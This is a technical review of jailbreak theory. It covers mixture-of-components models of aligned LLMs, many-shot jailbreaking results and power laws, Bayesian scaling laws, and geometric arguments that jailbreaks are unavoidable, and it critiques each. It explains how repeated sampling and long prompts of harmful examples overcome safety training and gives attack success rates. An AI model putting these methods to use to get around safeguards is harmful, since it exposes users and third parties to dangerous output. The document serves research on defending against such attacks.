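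This defence is easy to confuse with the repeated sampling attack because papers call both "best-of-n". The attacker needs only one harmful answer among N, and the chance of that is 1 − (1 − w)^N if every answer from P₋ is harmful. If w is 0.1, an attacker who sees 100 answers gets a harmful one with probability 99.997%, while a developer who shows only the safest of 100 answers lets a harmful one through with probability 10^−100. The defence is extremely strong until the prompt has moved nearly all the weight to P₋, and then it quickly becomes useless. The theorem assumes a scorer that never mistakes a bad answer for a good one, so a real system would be weaker.

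### The Llama 2 experiment

Wolf and colleagues tested the framework on Llama 2 13B chat, an aligned model from 2023. Nobody can extract the components of a real model, so the researchers built substitutes. They took statements that express the good or bad side of an attitude and fine-tuned a copy of the model on the bad ones. They report two behaviours in detail, "agreeableness" and "anti-immigration". Neither involves a harmful request that the model would refuse, so the experiment did not measure jailbreaks directly.

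They first estimated β, using the fine-tuned copy to stand in for P₋ and the unmodified chat model for P₊. For agreeableness, the KL divergence stayed above about 20 nats over the prompt lengths they tested. They computed it from eight-token continuations, so each token was on average about 12 times as likely under the fine-tuned copy as under the original. For anti-immigration, the divergence was about half as large.

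In a second experiment, the unmodified chat model stood in for the whole mixture. The researchers gave it longer and longer prompts written by another fine-tuned copy and measured how far apart the two models' next sentences were. If the chat model were a mixture with this copy as its ill-behaved component, the divergence should start near ln 1/α, fall by about β with each sentence and approach zero after about

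ln(1/α) / β sentences

A line fitted to the first three sentences gave a value of 3 for this ratio.

The researchers then checked the model's behaviour with ten prompts. They generated 32 answers after each sentence of a prompt and classified each answer by hand from its first sentence. After one sentence, all the answers were still good. The share of good answers then fell along a curve like the one the theory predicts, at a length Wolf and colleagues describe as similar to the predicted three sentences. A protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

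The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The predicted length came from the same model and prompt-writing method as the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Once the chat model's next sentences have nearly the same distribution as those of the ill-behaved copy, the two models must behave alike. A starting point and slope can be fitted to any two models that grow more similar as the prompt gets longer, whether or not one contains the other. The experiment does show that text from an ill-behaved model can make an aligned model act more like the ill-behaved one within a few sentences, as the theory requires, but a general tendency to continue in the style of the preceding text would produce the same result.

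The two experiments are also hard to reconcile, because the chat model served as the well-behaved component in the first and as the full mixture in the second, and the researchers formatted the text differently. They chose the first format because the chat model resisted misalignment under it. If the chat model were a fixed mixture that included the first ill-behaved copy, a few sentences from that copy should have changed its behaviour too. Format evidently mattered as well as content, and a single value of β for the model can't capture that.

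### Does alignment make bad behaviour easier to single out?

Wolf and colleagues repeated the second experiment on the base version of Llama 2 13B, which had no alignment training. The fitted β was 1 to 2 nats per sentence, about a fifth of the chat model's value in the same kind of test. They suggest that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer (lower α) but also make each sentence of bad text stronger evidence (higher β).

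The two effects could cancel. Suppose a base model has ln 1/α = 6 and β = 2, and alignment training raises these to 30 and 10. Both versions would reach even odds after three sentences, even though training cut the starting weight of P₋ from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 10 trillion. Training would then make the model much safer for ordinary users but no harder to jailbreak with a suitable prompt.

The researchers present this as an open conjecture, and their supporting comparison is rough. They formatted the base model's prompts differently, so alignment training was not the only difference between the two tests. The base model also produced bad answers after a single sentence, when all of the chat model's answers were still good. The base model's lower β may explain why its behaviour changed more gradually, but not why the change began sooner.

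The conjecture is also odd given the theory, because β depends only on the two components. If training merely shifts weight between them, only α changes. A fivefold increase in β would mean that training had changed the components themselves. This would fit the pruning results of Orgad and colleagues, who found that alignment training seemed to reorganise the parameters behind harmful answers. It would also mean that the simplest persona story, in which training selects among fixed characters, is incomplete.

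### Must an ill-behaved component stay ill-behaved?

The strongest assumption is that P₋ scores badly after every prompt. A model that ignores its prompt and produces a bad sentence 1% of the time has a positive probability of behaving badly, but no prompt can raise that probability above 1%. The theorem doesn't apply because this model has no ill-behaved component of fixed weight. The chance of two bad sentences in a row is 0.01², the chance of three is 0.01³, and so on, so the weight of a component that always behaves badly would have to be zero. The abstract's statement that prompts can trigger "any behavior that has a finite probability" therefore depends on its qualifier, "within the limits of this framework".

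Real models respond to their prompts, but they can also switch from bad behaviour to good partway through a text. A character in a story may reform, or a model may begin a harmful answer and then refuse, as Qi and colleagues trained models to do. Text that turns good can't belong to a component that stays bad after every prompt. Only text that never turns good counts towards α, and the share of such text shrinks as the model recovers more often. If that share approaches zero as texts get longer, the guarantee disappears.

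A second problem is that the framework treats the prompt and the answer as one stream of text from one source. In a conversation, hostile text usually comes from the user. If P₊ includes conversations between hostile users and a well-behaved assistant, it gives the users' text a reasonable probability, so that text is weak evidence for P₋. Training on such conversations could therefore protect a model by making each hostile sentence weaker evidence for P₋, even if α stayed the same.

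Wolf and colleagues relax one part of the distinguishability condition. Their proof still works if the evidence per sentence declines, provided the total grows without limit. For example, the nth sentence might add only β/√n nats. With β = 10 and ε = 0.1, four sentences would be enough for α = e^−20, and eight for α = e^−40. If the total evidence instead levelled off below ln 1/α, the prompt could never bring the ill-behaved component to even odds. This might happen in a model that gave less and less weight to repeated hostile text.

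The researchers answer several other objections in the paper:

- They score sentences one at a time, although the harm in an answer may lie in the whole. They reply that the proof works equally well with paragraphs as the unit, with different values of α and β.
- An attacker has no access to P₋ and so can't draw prompts from it. They reply that their fine-tuned substitute worked at roughly the rate the theory predicts. They also prove that most sufficiently long prompts drawn from P₋ succeed. With their estimates for Llama 2, prompts of six sentences would succeed at least 90% of the time. But building a substitute by fine-tuning requires a model whose parameters one can change, and the theorem does not cover prompts from a substitute.
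- The split into components may be artificial. They reply that models represent good and bad statements differently. A simple classifier that read the internal activity of two LLaMA models told them apart with an average accuracy of about 95% across 100 behaviours.

The last reply is the least convincing. A model can distinguish kind statements from cruel ones without generating text by choosing between a kind source and a cruel one. The researchers give an approximate argument linking the two and leave a closer study of the decomposition to future work.

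The result also applies only to models with frozen parameters and normal generation. Wolf and colleagues suggest that activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it runs, might fix the weakness.

### Later tests of the mixture

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) object in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* that earlier accounts of this kind, including Wolf and colleagues', are mainly theoretical and lack direct validation in realistic model behaviour. This gives too little credit to the Llama 2 experiment, but it is a fair criticism of the components, which that experiment assumed.

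Zhang and colleagues looked for the components in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts text and images. They recorded its internal activity as it answered under different prompts and fitted mixture models with one to four clusters to the recordings. They compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion, which favours a close fit but penalises extra parameters; lower scores are better. Two clusters had the lowest score, 96,813. Three clusters scored 100,323, and one and four clusters both scored higher than that.

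The result gives some support to a two-component model but doesn't prove it. The researchers varied the prompts themselves, so the two clusters of internal activity could reflect two broad kinds of prompt. The clusters also don't show whether the ill-behaved component stays ill-behaved after every possible prompt, which Theorem 1 requires.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test closer to actual jailbreaks. Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B towards particular characters and then tried jailbreak prompts that matched those characters. The prompts almost never worked on the original aligned models but worked much more often on the fine-tuned ones. In mixture terms, fine-tuning raised a character's starting weight, and a matching prompt then raised it far enough to bring out the character's behaviour. The failures on the original models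 show that text in a bad character's style is often not enough by itself. This is consistent with Theorem 1, which guarantees only that some prompt works.

### From weights to success rates

Theorem 1 gives a sufficient prompt length and an expected score. It does not give an attack success rate (ASR), which also depends on how often each component produces an answer that the judge counts as harmful. Zhang and colleagues make the missing step explicit. If p₋ and p₊ are the chances of a harmful answer from the two components, and w is the weight of P₋ after the prompt, then

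elicitation probability = p₊ + (p₋ − p₊) × w

Suppose the well-behaved component gives a harmful answer 1% of the time (p₊) and the ill-behaved component does so 60% of the time (p₋). At even odds between the two, the prompt yields a harmful answer 30.5% of the time, and more evidence cannot raise this above 60%. The ill-behaved component may also comply with a request for help with a crime but give a wrong or useless answer. A low success rate could therefore mean that the prompt provided too little evidence or that the ill-behaved component was not very capable.

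Predicting the ASR of a whole test set would require these quantities for every request and the evidence that each of the attacker's prompts carries. Wolf and colleagues estimated α and β for two attitudes in one family of models, with β ranging from 5 to 20. If α = e^−20 and ε = 0.1, raising β from 5 to 20 reduces the sufficient length from five sentences to two.

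## Do examples inside a prompt act as evidence that changes the model's behaviour?

Examples in a prompt shift a model's behaviour much as evidence would, and in experiments on 2023 models, a few hundred examples often overrode safety training. It is less clear that models combine the examples by Bayes' rule, because non-Bayesian formulas fit the measurements about equally well.

### Learning from a prompt

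If a prompt lists English words with their French translations, a language model will usually translate the next word too. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model picks up the task from the prompt while its parameters stay fixed. Xie and colleagues proposed in 2022 that it approximates Bayesian inference over kinds of text, which is the mixture account from the previous section with the examples as evidence. On this view, the examples make a list of translations the most probable kind of text, but they don't teach the model French.

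In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker tries to overcome a model's refusals by filling a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests and putting a new request at the end. The attack became practical in 2023, when developers greatly lengthened the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

### The 2024 experiments

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tested the attack on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. They summarise the results for Claude 2.0 by noting that the attack did not work at all with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. The detailed results are less tidy. Claude 2.0 insulted users in more than half of its replies after only about 8 examples, and in more than 90% after 256. Requests that break AI companies' usage policies were harder, and none of the four categories came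 close to 100%:

| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The researchers also measured the probability that a model gave to particular harmful answers. Such measurements can detect a change long before a harmful answer would turn up in a sample. With n examples in the prompt, the results followed a power law:

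average of −ln P(harmful answer) = C × n^(−a) + L

C sets the starting level, a sets how quickly examples take effect, and L is the value that the curve approaches as n grows. If L is zero, the relation is a straight line on log-log axes, with an intercept that depends on C and a slope of −a. (Hughes and colleagues found a separate power law in the number of attempts, which a later section covers.)

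Anil and colleagues found similar power laws when they gave ordinary question-answering tasks to the base version of Claude 2.0. They concluded that many-shot jailbreaking probably relies on the same mechanism as other in-context learning. If so, developers would find it hard to prevent many-shot jailbreaking without damaging the model's ability to learn from harmless examples in a prompt.

The power law doesn't translate directly into a success rate. For a long answer, −ln P adds up over all the tokens of one exact text, while the success rate counts any harmful answer, however it is worded. With 64 examples in the prompt, −ln P on the policy-breaking requests was still in the hundreds of nats, although up to 37% of Claude 2.0's sampled replies were harmful.

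### Why a higher intercept only delays success

Anil and colleagues tracked the power law while training models further for alignment, both on example answers and by reinforcement learning. The intercept rose, so harmful answers became rarer when the prompt held few examples, but the slope did not get flatter. They then trained models specifically on prompts with up to ten harmful examples followed by a harmless answer. In tests with up to 30 examples, the intercept again rose and the slope again did not flatten.

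For a yes/no question, the harmful answer is a single word, and the probability that the model gives it is the success rate. Suppose L is zero.

| C | a | P(harmful answer) with one example | Examples needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.000045 | about 210 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.000000002 | about 830 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.000045 | about 43,000 |

Doubling *C* makes the harmful answer about 22,000 times rarer in a prompt with one example, but the attacker needs only four times as many examples to raise its probability to 50%. Halving *a* changes nothing at one example but multiplies the number needed for 50% by about 200. A higher *C* could still be enough to protect a model with a short context window, as the researchers acknowledge. Raising *L* to 3 would cap the probability at about 5% however long the prompt, but *L* did not change noticeably during training either.

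### A scaling law from Bayes' rule

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a different curve by assuming that the model is an ideal Bayesian learner. Their law allows for any number of components. With two, the probability of the behaviour shown in the examples is

p(n) = [α u^(Kn+1) + (1 − α) v^(Kn+1)] / [α u^(Kn) + (1 − α) v^(Kn)]

As in the previous section, α is the starting weight of the ill-behaved component. That component gives the behaviour probability u, and the other gives it a lower probability, v. With the efficiency K, one example can count as more or less than one unit of evidence. The derivation treats all the examples as identical.

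The formula is Bayes' rule in another form. After n examples, the odds of the ill-behaved component are α/(1 − α) × (u/v)^(Kn), and p(n) is the average of u and v under the resulting weights. If u is 0.9, v is 0.01 and K is 0.025, each example adds about 0.11 nats of evidence:

| Examples | p(n) if α = 0.001 | p(n) if α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 32 | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 52% | 1.1% |
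| 128 | 90% | 58% |
| 256 | 90% | 90% |

If the ill-behaved component starts out a thousand times rarer, it takes about 123 examples to reach even odds instead of about 61, but the final level stays the same.

### How well the Bayesian law fits

Arora and colleagues first tested the law on small models they trained from scratch. All the training text came in equal shares from five hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that emit symbols. The researchers therefore knew that the true starting weights were equal, and the fitted weights came out roughly equal too. The researchers then tested the law on seven released models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters.

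They compared the law with a power law, a bounded power law that also levels off when there are few examples, and a logistic (S-shaped) curve in the logarithm of n. The table gives each curve's typical error as a fraction of the average measured probability, so lower is better.

| Test | Bayesian | Power law | Bounded power law | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, whole curve | 0.0279 | 0.0274 | 0.0272 | 0.0268 |
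| Small models, rest of the curve predicted from its first 5% | 0.0493 | 0.0621 | 0.1138 | 0.0814 |
| Small models after fine-tuning on one source | 0.0704 | 0.0695 | 0.0687 | 0.0684 |
| Small models after DPO | 0.0852 | 0.0847 | 0.0839 | 0.0834 |
| Seven released models, whole curve | 0.1628 | 0.1675 | 0.1637 | 0.1599 |

The Bayesian law had the largest error in all three whole-curve tests on small models, though by tiny margins. It was clearly better only at predicting the rest of a curve from the first 5%, where it was the most accurate for all five model sizes. Given 10% or 20% of the curve, it was the most accurate for only two sizes, and given 50%, for one. On the released models, the logistic curve fitted best, and the difference between it and the Bayesian law was statistically significant.

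The average for the released models also hides a poor fit on harmful requests. For these requests, the researchers measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with a fixed compliant phrase, and did not judge whole answers. The Bayesian law's error ranged from 0.19 to 1.21 across the seven models, but was no higher than 0.19 on any other data set. At an error of 1.21, the curve typically missed by more than the average probability it was meant to predict. The rival curves did about as badly. The abstract's claim that Bayesian laws "accurately predict" when suppressed behaviour will return is too strong for these requests.

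### Does training change only the starting weight?

The law's parameters can be used to test the simplest explanation of alignment, which is that training merely makes the ill-behaved component less likely. If that is true, α should fall while u, v and K stay the same.

Arora and colleagues found that this held on the small models only when training was light. Fine-tuning on text from one of the five sources shifted the starting weights towards that source, but enough fine-tuning also made the models worse at predicting the other four. DPO even made them worse at predicting the source it was supposed to favour.

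The starting weights also shifted more slowly in larger models, so these needed more fine-tuning before the unwanted behaviour stopped coming back. The largest had only 114 million parameters, but Anil and colleagues had found a related pattern in the much larger Claude 2.0 family, where bigger models had steeper slopes and needed fewer examples.

Arora and colleagues compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and concluded that alignment "merely modifies the prior", meaning α, but their fitted values of u and K also changed. On harmful requests, u fell from 0.85 in the base version to 0.39 in the aligned one, while K rose from 0.015 to 0.035. On three tests of unpleasant personality traits, u instead rose from about 0.6 to nearly 1, and K fell to between a quarter and two-fifths of its former value. Alignment evidently changed the components and the strength of the evidence as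 well as the weights, as Wolf and colleagues' measurements on Llama 2 had already suggested. A u of 0.39 would also limit the probability of the compliant opening phrase to 39%, however many examples the prompt contained. The results do support a more modest finding, that the aligned model started with a lower probability of unsafe behaviour and that enough examples still brought the behaviour back.

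### Training that did flatten the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found the same power law in the aligned Llama 3.1 8B and changed its slope by fine-tuning the model on about 4,000 prompts. These included many-shot attacks that ended in a proper answer, ordinary conversations, and a few number puzzles. They tested the model on three sets of harmful requests and one set in which the examples showed an assistant insulting its users.

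After fine-tuning, harmful answers no longer became more probable with more examples on three of the four sets. On the remaining set they still did, but more slowly. Two language models judged whether the replies to the longest attacks, with 28 or 48 examples, were appropriate:

| Data set | Appropriate replies before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 54–56% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71% | 99% |
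| Harmful requests, set 3 | 78–79% | 96% |
| Insults | 3–4% | 97–100% |

The fine-tuned model could still learn a harmless task from examples as well as before, and it refused fewer harmless requests that looked harmful. The fine-tuning therefore protected the model without the general damage to in-context learning that Anil and colleagues had worried about. In Bayesian terms, it made harmful examples count for almost nothing as evidence without changing how much other examples counted, which no change in α could do.

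Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that they succeeded where the earlier study failed because their training data included attacks with made-up speaker labels. The range of prompt lengths may matter as much. They trained on prompts with 8 to 49 examples (up to 65 for insults) and tested with at most 48, so they never tested the model on attacks much longer than those in its training. The earlier study used at most 10 examples in training and up to 30 in testing. On the set where the slope remained, Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks would begin at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That was four times what their setup could handle, but less than half the length of the longest prompts in the 2024 experiments.

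### Posterior reweighting in models that take images

Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the evidence account to models that accept images as well as text. Their central proposition is the formula at the end of the previous section, which links the chance of a harmful answer to the weight of the harmful component. In the simplest version, each harmful example adds the same amount to that component's log odds.

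Success rates rose with the number of examples in every model they tested. For attacks that used text only, the results included these:

| Harmful examples | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.5% | 19.3% | 10.8% |
| 4 | 43.5% | 37.6% | 29.2% |
| 8 | 53.1% | 40.1% | 35.7% |
| 12 | 61.7% | 50.5% | 46.9% |

The rates start well above zero because the researchers also altered the final request to weaken refusals. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the examples less cleanly than the 2024 one.

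The theory fits the direction of the change better than its shape. For GPT-5.4, the log odds of success rose by 1.2 with the first four examples, by 0.3 with the next four and by 0.5 with the last four. The other two models in the table also gained more than twice as much from the first four as from either later group. If every example gave equal evidence, the log odds would rise by the same amount each time, provided the harmful component always complied and the safe one never did. Later examples may repeat what earlier ones already showed, or the harmful component may itself refuse some requests, which would flatten the curve near the top. The success rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

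Zhang and colleagues also tested the theory's predictions against results they had not used for fitting. Their formula used the number of harmful examples, their share of the prompt and two other features of the attack. Its predictions were accurate, differing from the measured success rates by about 3.5 percentage points (root mean square). But the formula is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. It does not separately estimate the harmful component's weight, so its accuracy does not confirm the proposition. The proposition follows from the rules of probability if one assumes two components with fixed rates of harmful answers, so only that assumption needs testing.

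### Harmless examples as counter-evidence

If harmful examples are evidence for one component, examples of refusal should be evidence for the other. Both research groups found that they were, though the effect was often modest. Anil and colleagues placed 20 refusals before an attack with 205 examples, and its success rate on requests involving deception fell only from 61% to 54%. A written warning before and after the attack cut the rate to 2%. Measured in log odds of success, the warning had about 15 times the effect of the 20 refusals. Bayes' rule allows one passage to be far stronger evidence than another, but the theory does not predict the size of this difference.

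Zhang and colleagues added five harmless examples to every prompt sent to Qwen3-VL-8B, which lowered the success rate of text attacks on AdvBench from 54.7% to 41.3%. It also lowered the model's score on a set of general ability tests by nearly two points. A version that used a separate detector to decide when to add the examples lowered the attack success rate to 28.5% and lost only 0.6 points on the ability tests. However, that version could also refuse outright when the detector rated a prompt as very risky, so some of the improvement may come from those refusals rather than from the examples acting as counter-evidence.

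### What would show that models apply Bayes' rule?

Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners, because other curves fit as well. A rival mechanism comes from Anil and colleagues, who analysed a simplified model in which one attention head, a part that gathers information from earlier tokens, averages a summary of all the examples. As the number of examples, n, grows, the average settles, and the gap between the expected success probability and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n. This gives a power law without any weighing of hypotheses. Arora and colleagues object that real curves, unlike a pure power law, also level off when there are few examples. Their objection is weakened by the fact that the derivation is an approximation for large n.

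The two mechanisms do differ for long prompts. Under averaging, doubling the number of examples halves the remaining gap. With two fixed components, the gap shrinks exponentially, so in the worked example above every 20 further examples would cut it to about a tenth. The Bayesian and power-law curves also differ in how training affects the number of examples an attacker needs. Each thousandfold cut in α adds the same number, about 61 in the worked example, whereas a higher intercept in the power law multiplies the number.

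Published curves are poorly suited to such tests because they average over many requests. If each example provides more evidence for some requests than for others, some curves will rise early and others late. Their average can then climb as gradually as a power law even when each curve is sharply S-shaped. Researchers would need to fit a separate curve for each request.

If examples are independent pieces of evidence, only their total should matter. Zhang and colleagues spread the same examples over several turns of a conversation, saw the same upward trend, and concluded that placement does not matter. But with four or eight examples, the success rates for Qwen3-VL-8B were 2 to 7 points lower than when the examples came all at once, a difference that simple counting of evidence does not explain.

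A more demanding test changes the starting weights and the evidence separately. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats examples as evidence and activation steering as a change in the starting weights. It predicts that behaviour will change suddenly at some number of examples and that steering will move that point. The researchers fitted this statistical model to behaviour in five tests of a language model's persona, and could then predict where the sudden change would occur. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to a single curve, because one set of parameters has to account for both kinds of intervention.

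Even so, a system that added up a score and passed it through an S-shaped function would behave the same way. Bayesian updating differs in that each step must equal the logarithm of the ratio of the example's probabilities under the two components. Testing this requires estimating both probabilities without using the success curve. Wolf and colleagues attempted something similar by using a fine-tuned copy of Llama 2 to stand in for the ill-behaved component, but neither the Bayesian scaling law study nor the posterior-reweighting study measured the components independently in a released model.

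## Does the number of possible harmful answers make jailbreaks unavoidable?

A large number of possible harmful answers does not by itself make jailbreaks unavoidable. Su, Kempe and Ullrich prove that an attacker will usually succeed if harmful answers are a large enough share of everything a model could say, but the guarantee holds only for models that spread their probability fairly evenly over the possibilities, whereas alignment training concentrates it on some of them. Su and colleagues described jailbreaking as "unpreventable under reasonable assumptions" in their abstract for NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, so most of the argument is about how reasonable those assumptions are.

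The proof relies on the geometry of probability distributions, and its main steps come from earlier proofs about image classifiers. Unlike the mixture theorem, it does not assume an ill-behaved component.

### Concepts, queries and the training text

Su and colleagues let the attacker change a prompt's query (how the user asks) but not its concept (what the user asks about), because changing the concept would make it a different request. For example, "Give me a recipe for sponge cake" and "List the steps for baking a sponge cake" have the same concept but different queries.

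The theory also assumes that the right answers in the training text depend only on the concept in a request, and that a well-trained model copies this pattern. If a model copied it perfectly, rewording a request would never change the answers, so no jailbreak could exist. The theory therefore applies only to a model that has learned the pattern well enough to know harmful answers but not well enough to ignore the wording.

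Theorem 1 covers the first half of this. It is a PAC-Bayesian bound, which limits how much worse trained models do on new data than on their training data, with an allowance that grows as training moves the distribution over models away from one fixed in advance. In simplified form it reads:

average error on harmful prompts ≤ (training error + G) / h

The error is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the source of the training text assign to the same set of answers, so it lies between 0 and 1. G is the allowance for unseen prompts, which shrinks as the number of training prompts grows, and h is the share of harmful prompts in the training distribution. If the right-hand side is small, a pretrained model's answers to direct harmful requests are much like those in its training text.

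Dividing by h weakens the bound considerably. Su and colleagues estimate that G is small enough to be informative, assuming a model with up to a billion parameters. But if harmful prompts made up 0.2% of the training distribution, dividing by h would multiply the bound by 500. A training error and allowance totaling 0.01 would then give a limit of 5, which is useless for a quantity that can't exceed 1.

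The conclusion is still plausible without the theorem, because the base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to most of Qi and colleagues' instructions. Theorem 1 explains why a model that imitates its sources would be expected to do this, but it does not cover what happens after alignment training.

### From answers to zones

In Theorem 2, the aligned model has n possible answers to one harmful concept, of which k are harmful and the rest, including refusals, are safe. For each prompt, the model gives the n answers probabilities that add up to 1. The set of all such lists of probabilities is called a simplex. With three answers, it is a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one answer. Each prompt corresponds to a point inside the triangle or on its edge.

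Su and colleagues divide the simplex into two zones using a threshold t. Harmful answers have a total probability of at least t in the harmful zone and less than t in the safe zone. For a fixed prompt, this total is the elicitation probability, so at t = 0.1, a prompt counts as a jailbreak if it yields a harmful answer at least one time in ten.

The attacker starts from a point in the safe zone and can reword the query to move the point by up to ε, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in all n probabilities. Moving 0.02 of probability from a refusal to a harmful answer changes two probabilities by 0.02 each, so it counts as a move of 0.04. A move of ε can therefore raise the total harmful probability by at most ε/2, and the attacker can reach the harmful zone from exactly those points whose total harmful probability is at least t − ε/2.

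The remaining step is to work out how often the model's outputs fall out of reach. Su and colleagues first measure how much of the simplex is out of reach, as if every point in it were equally likely. They then correct for the fact that a model favours some regions over others. For a randomly worded query, the probability that the output is already in the harmful zone, or within the attacker's reach of it, is at least

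1 − γ_s × (1 − Φ(a_ε))

with

a_ε = a + ε√(n − 1)

a ≈ [k − 1 − (n − 1)t] / √[(n − 1)t(1 − t)]

- Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Φ(a_ε) estimates the share of the simplex that lies in the harmful zone or within reach of it.
- a locates the edge of the harmful zone before the attacker does anything. It rises with the number of harmful answers, k, and falls as the threshold rises.
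- a_ε adds the effect of the attacker's reach, which grows with the square root of the number of answers.
- γ_s measures how strongly the model favours the safe points that are out of reach. It is the highest density of the model's outputs in that region, divided by the density of a uniform distribution over the simplex.

The formula for a is exact only in the limit as n grows. With 1,000 answers, 10 of them harmful, and t = 0.01, it implies that 38% of the simplex is in the harmful zone, while the exact figure is about 46%.

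### A worked example

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful, the threshold is 0.1 and ε is 0.05. Then a is about −0.09, a_ε is about 1.49 and Φ(a_ε) is about 0.93. Under a uniform distribution, the total harmful probability follows a beta distribution, so the share of the simplex within reach can also be calculated exactly, and it is 99.8%. Most of the difference comes from the ε term, which uses ½, the largest possible value of √[t(1 − t)], instead of the actual value, 0.3.

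| γ_s | Guaranteed probability, Su and colleagues' formula | Guaranteed probability, exact share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| 15 | none | 0.97 |
| 500 | none | none |

"None" means that the formula gives a negative number, which is uninformative because every probability is at least zero. The attacker might still succeed every time, but this no longer follows from the theorem.

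The formula is informative only if ε is less than 2t. With 10 harmful answers, t = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, it gives 0.90 for γ_s = 1, 0.49 for γ_s = 5 and nothing for γ_s = 10. But an attacker with ε = 0.05 can add 0.025 to the harmful probability of any output, which is enough to cross the threshold of 0.01, so the true probability is 1 whatever γ_s is.

Even the 93% in the first row is less alarming than it looks. At γ_s = 1 the model's outputs are spread evenly over the simplex, so the harmful answers have an average probability of 10%, and about half of all outputs are in the harmful zone before any attack. The other outputs within the attacker's reach already have a harmful probability of at least 7.5%, which the attack raises to 10%. Crossing that threshold makes little difference to someone who samples repeatedly, since a 90% chance of getting a harmful answer takes 22 attempts at 10% and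 30 at 7.5%.

The paper's slides define a jailbreak more loosely, as the extraction of a single unintended response. Under that definition, an attacker who can keep trying needs only a nonzero probability of eliciting such a response, and the result follows from the KL-penalised optimum without a geometric argument.

### How far can the attacker move the output?

The reach ε is an assumption about the model's behaviour, although it looks like one about the attacker. The theorem doesn't derive how far an attacker's edits to the text move the answer probabilities. It assumes that some query will produce whatever nearby distribution the attacker needs.

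An attacker targeting an image classifier can produce any image within the permitted distance, so it is safe to assume that every point in that range is reachable. With a language model, the attacker can reach only the output distributions that some prompt produces. A distribution in the harmful zone may be only 0.05 away from the model's current output, yet no prompt may produce it.

The jailbreaks that worry developers also move the model's output distribution much further. Raising the harmful probability from 0.1% to 50% requires an ε of about 1, half the greatest possible distance. Assuming that an attacker can move any output distribution that far in any direction already implies that every model has jailbreaks with a threshold of 50%, so the rest of the proof is unnecessary for that conclusion.

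Researchers could measure realistic values of ε by rewording requests and comparing the resulting answer probabilities. The size of the change would probably depend on the original probabilities and on which answers become more likely. If a model is trained well against rewording, for example, a new wording might shift a lot of probability between different refusals but almost none towards a harmful answer, and a single ε can't express that difference.

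### What counts as one answer?

The number of harmful answers matters only relative to the number of safe ones. In the worked example, harmful answers make up 10% of the total and the threshold is also 10%, so the edge of the harmful zone is near the middle of the distribution. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers are harmful and everything else stays the same, a_ε falls to about −8, and the guarantee disappears even at γ_s = 1. Increasing n then puts the attacker in a worse position, because a falls faster than ε√(n − 1) rises.

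The share of possible answers that are harmful depends on how one counts them. A refusal can be worded in thousands of ways, and so can a harmful answer. Suppose a researcher lists 1,000 possible answers, 100 of them harmful, and then adds 9,000 more wordings of a refusal as separate answers. The harmful share drops from 10% to 1% and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies, although the model hasn't changed. Listing more wordings of the harmful answers would raise the share.

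Weighting each answer, such as by its probability under the reference model, could avoid the problem, because splitting an answer into several wordings would leave the total weight unchanged. The theorem instead gives every answer the same weight, so its uniform distribution depends on how one chooses to list the answers and has no particular connection with what language models tend to write.

### Why a well-aligned model escapes the bound

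The theorem's other comparison with a uniform distribution, γ_s, causes a more serious difficulty. At a randomly chosen point of a simplex with 1,000 answers, probability is spread thinly over nearly all of them, and even the most likely answer has a probability of about 0.7% on average. Aligned models instead concentrate probability on a few answers, as the stock refusals of Qi and colleagues' Llama 2 model showed.

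Suppose that, for every wording of a request, a model gives one particular refusal a probability of at least 50% and keeps the total for harmful answers below 7.5%. The refusal has a probability of at least 50% in only (½)^999 of the simplex. All of the model's outputs lie in this region, so their density there must be high enough to make γ_s at least 2^999, a number with 301 digits. The bound in the worked example gives no information for any γ_s above about 440, even with the exact share.

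The probability that an output is out of reach is the model's density added up over the unreachable region. Su and colleagues replace the density with its highest value, γ_s, which is a good approximation only if the density is fairly flat. When training concentrates the outputs on safe answers, γ_s is huge and the region's volume is tiny, so their product is uninformative about that probability. In this example, the attacker with ε = 0.05 would fail every time, because no output is close enough to the threshold.

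Strictly speaking, γ_s is infinite for any real model. There are finitely many prompts of a given length, so they produce finitely many points, and a finite set of points has no finite density. Blurring the points slightly would give them a finite density, but the blurred points would no longer correspond to prompts an attacker can send.

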